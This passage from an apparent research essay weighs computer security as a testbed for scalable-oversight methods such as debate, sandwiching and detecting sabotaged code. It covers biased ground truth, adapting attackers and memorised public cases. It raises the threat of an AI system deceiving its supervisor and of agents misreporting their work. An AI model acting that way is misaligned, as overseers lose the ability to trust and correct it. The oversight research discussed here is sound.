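- **Code without security claims.** *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* mentions work by Rein in 2024, in which models debated about code before people with no coding experience. The results were mostly negative. The judges may simply have known too little, since debate probably helps only people who can already follow the subject to some extent.
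- **Security without human judges.** *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes a game in which one AI system tries to spot code that another has sabotaged. It also includes a debate game and two others. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate did best for a given difference in strength, but every method worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.
- **People and AI, but no verdicts.** Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, observed 24 novices and 24 experts for 109 hours as they worked out what two compiled programs did. With AI help, the novices understood programs about twice as fast and reached the experts' level, while the experts gained almost nothing.

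The last result is promising for sandwiching because it shows that AI can close much of the gap between novices and experts. But the participants used AI to understand a program, and didn't have to decide whether to believe an AI system that might be wrong or trying to mislead them.

*LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) describes an unpublished experiment that was closer in this respect. Master's students looked for vulnerabilities in six pieces of code, some with highlights on the lines that an AI detector rated most relevant. The paper analyses the reasons the students gave for their decisions.

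As of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a frontier AI lab using such oversight protocols in production, and of no research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output. Labs do use AI to review AI, but that doesn't mean they use these protocols.

The main problem for curl is the volume of reports, which the debate experiments hardly address. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues expected participants to need 15 minutes for one debate, including the questionnaires. At that speed, one judge would need two and a half hours to get through ten reports a day, and some members of curl's security team had three hours a week. A panel of judges might be more accurate but would multiply the total time spent on each report.

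### Late answers come from a biased sample

The most serious objection is to scoring human verdicts against what happens later. We mainly learn the truth about flaws that somebody finds, exploits or reports, and these tend to be in more popular programs and easier to notice than the flaws that stay hidden.

This can make a worse method look better. Suppose two teams review the same code with different methods. Within a year, 80% of the obvious flaws they missed come to light, but only 10% of the subtle ones:

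| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaws missed | 20 | 5 |
| Subtle flaws missed | 10 | 60 |
| All flaws missed | 30 | 65 |
| Missed flaws that come to light | 17 | 10 |

B seems better when judged by the flaws that were discovered, although it missed more than twice as many. Testing more code wouldn't correct this, because the larger sample would have the same bias.

Public records also leave out some known flaws. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* cites research showing that developers fix a substantial share of real vulnerabilities without a CVE number or public advisory. A researcher who checked warnings only against the CVE list would count a correct warning about one of these vulnerabilities as a false alarm.

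Sandwiching avoids part of the problem because experts can grade a random sample of verdicts straight away. Planted flaws also help because the researchers know about all of them. But experts miss subtle flaws, and people can plant only the kinds they have thought of. Researchers can combine these sources and check whether they favour the same method. If they don't, the late answers are the least reliable for comparing methods, even though each one may be correct.

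Answers can also arrive too late to be useful. Developers closed one gap in an official patch nine and a half years after the first repair. Learning that late how well people supervised a 2026 model would be of little use.

### Attackers, old cases and secrets

A result about malware may not last, because attackers who know what a checker looks for can change their programs to avoid it. A reader who replied to Epp's article warned that the checks themselves then become a target.

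Attackers adapt, which makes security a better test in one respect. An AI system trying to deceive its supervisor would adapt too, and a method that worked only on honest mistakes would be of little use against it. But a malware writer is usually trying to fool both the AI and its supervisor, while oversight researchers worry that the AI itself will deceive its supervisor. Debate comes closer to that case because it can require a capable model to argue for a false answer.

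Models may also have seen public cases during training. A model that remembers the official patch for a flaw can appear to reason its way to the answer, so a supervisor who trusts it will seem to have judged well. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) reduces this risk by including vulnerabilities that weren't public. It also checks AI agents' claims about their work against external tests, and no AI judge decides the grades.

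Secret cases also prevent other researchers from checking the experiment. Nobody should show an unrepaired flaw in a widely used program to hundreds of paid participants. Researchers can publish the case once users have the fix, but new models may then learn it. They can also write new flaws for the experiment, as the organisers of DARPA's contest did for most of theirs, but these may be less realistic. The best evidence on claims about attacks by foreign states may stay secret for decades, and there is no good substitute.

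### From crashes to intent

Success with crashes may not carry over to claims about intent. A judge can settle a debate about a crash by running the program, but in a debate about why someone wrote the code, both sides may have good arguments, and the evidence that would settle it may be on a computer in another country. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis that the same mechanism works where no program can check the answer.

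Security researchers could at least test how quickly a supervision method gets worse as claims become harder to check. They could start with crashes, then move to patches that experts have examined, files whose purpose later became clear, and finally attributions confirmed by a confession. Few such attributions exist, and a method that judged them well might still fail on attacks by a disciplined foreign spy agency.

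### What would carry over to other fields

If people couldn't tell real security flaws from invented ones with the help of a debate, even when a program could have settled the question, it would be hard to trust debate where no such program exists. But the failure could be specific to security, since someone who can't follow an argument about computer memory might do well with one about a budget.

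Success in security would be good evidence that the method works for claims of the same form, with judges of similar skill and models of similar strength. It would be weaker evidence for stronger models, because success rates tend to fall as the supervised system improves. It also wouldn't show that the judges could decide what an AI system should value, since whether a vulnerability report is correct doesn't depend on the judge's preferences.

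AI research is an obvious place to apply such a result, but the necessary evidence is often missing. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out research, mostly in computing. The developers of 83% of them had released the code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or records needed to repeat a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether a finding was new. A judge who asked for a reproducer, as in security, would often not get one.
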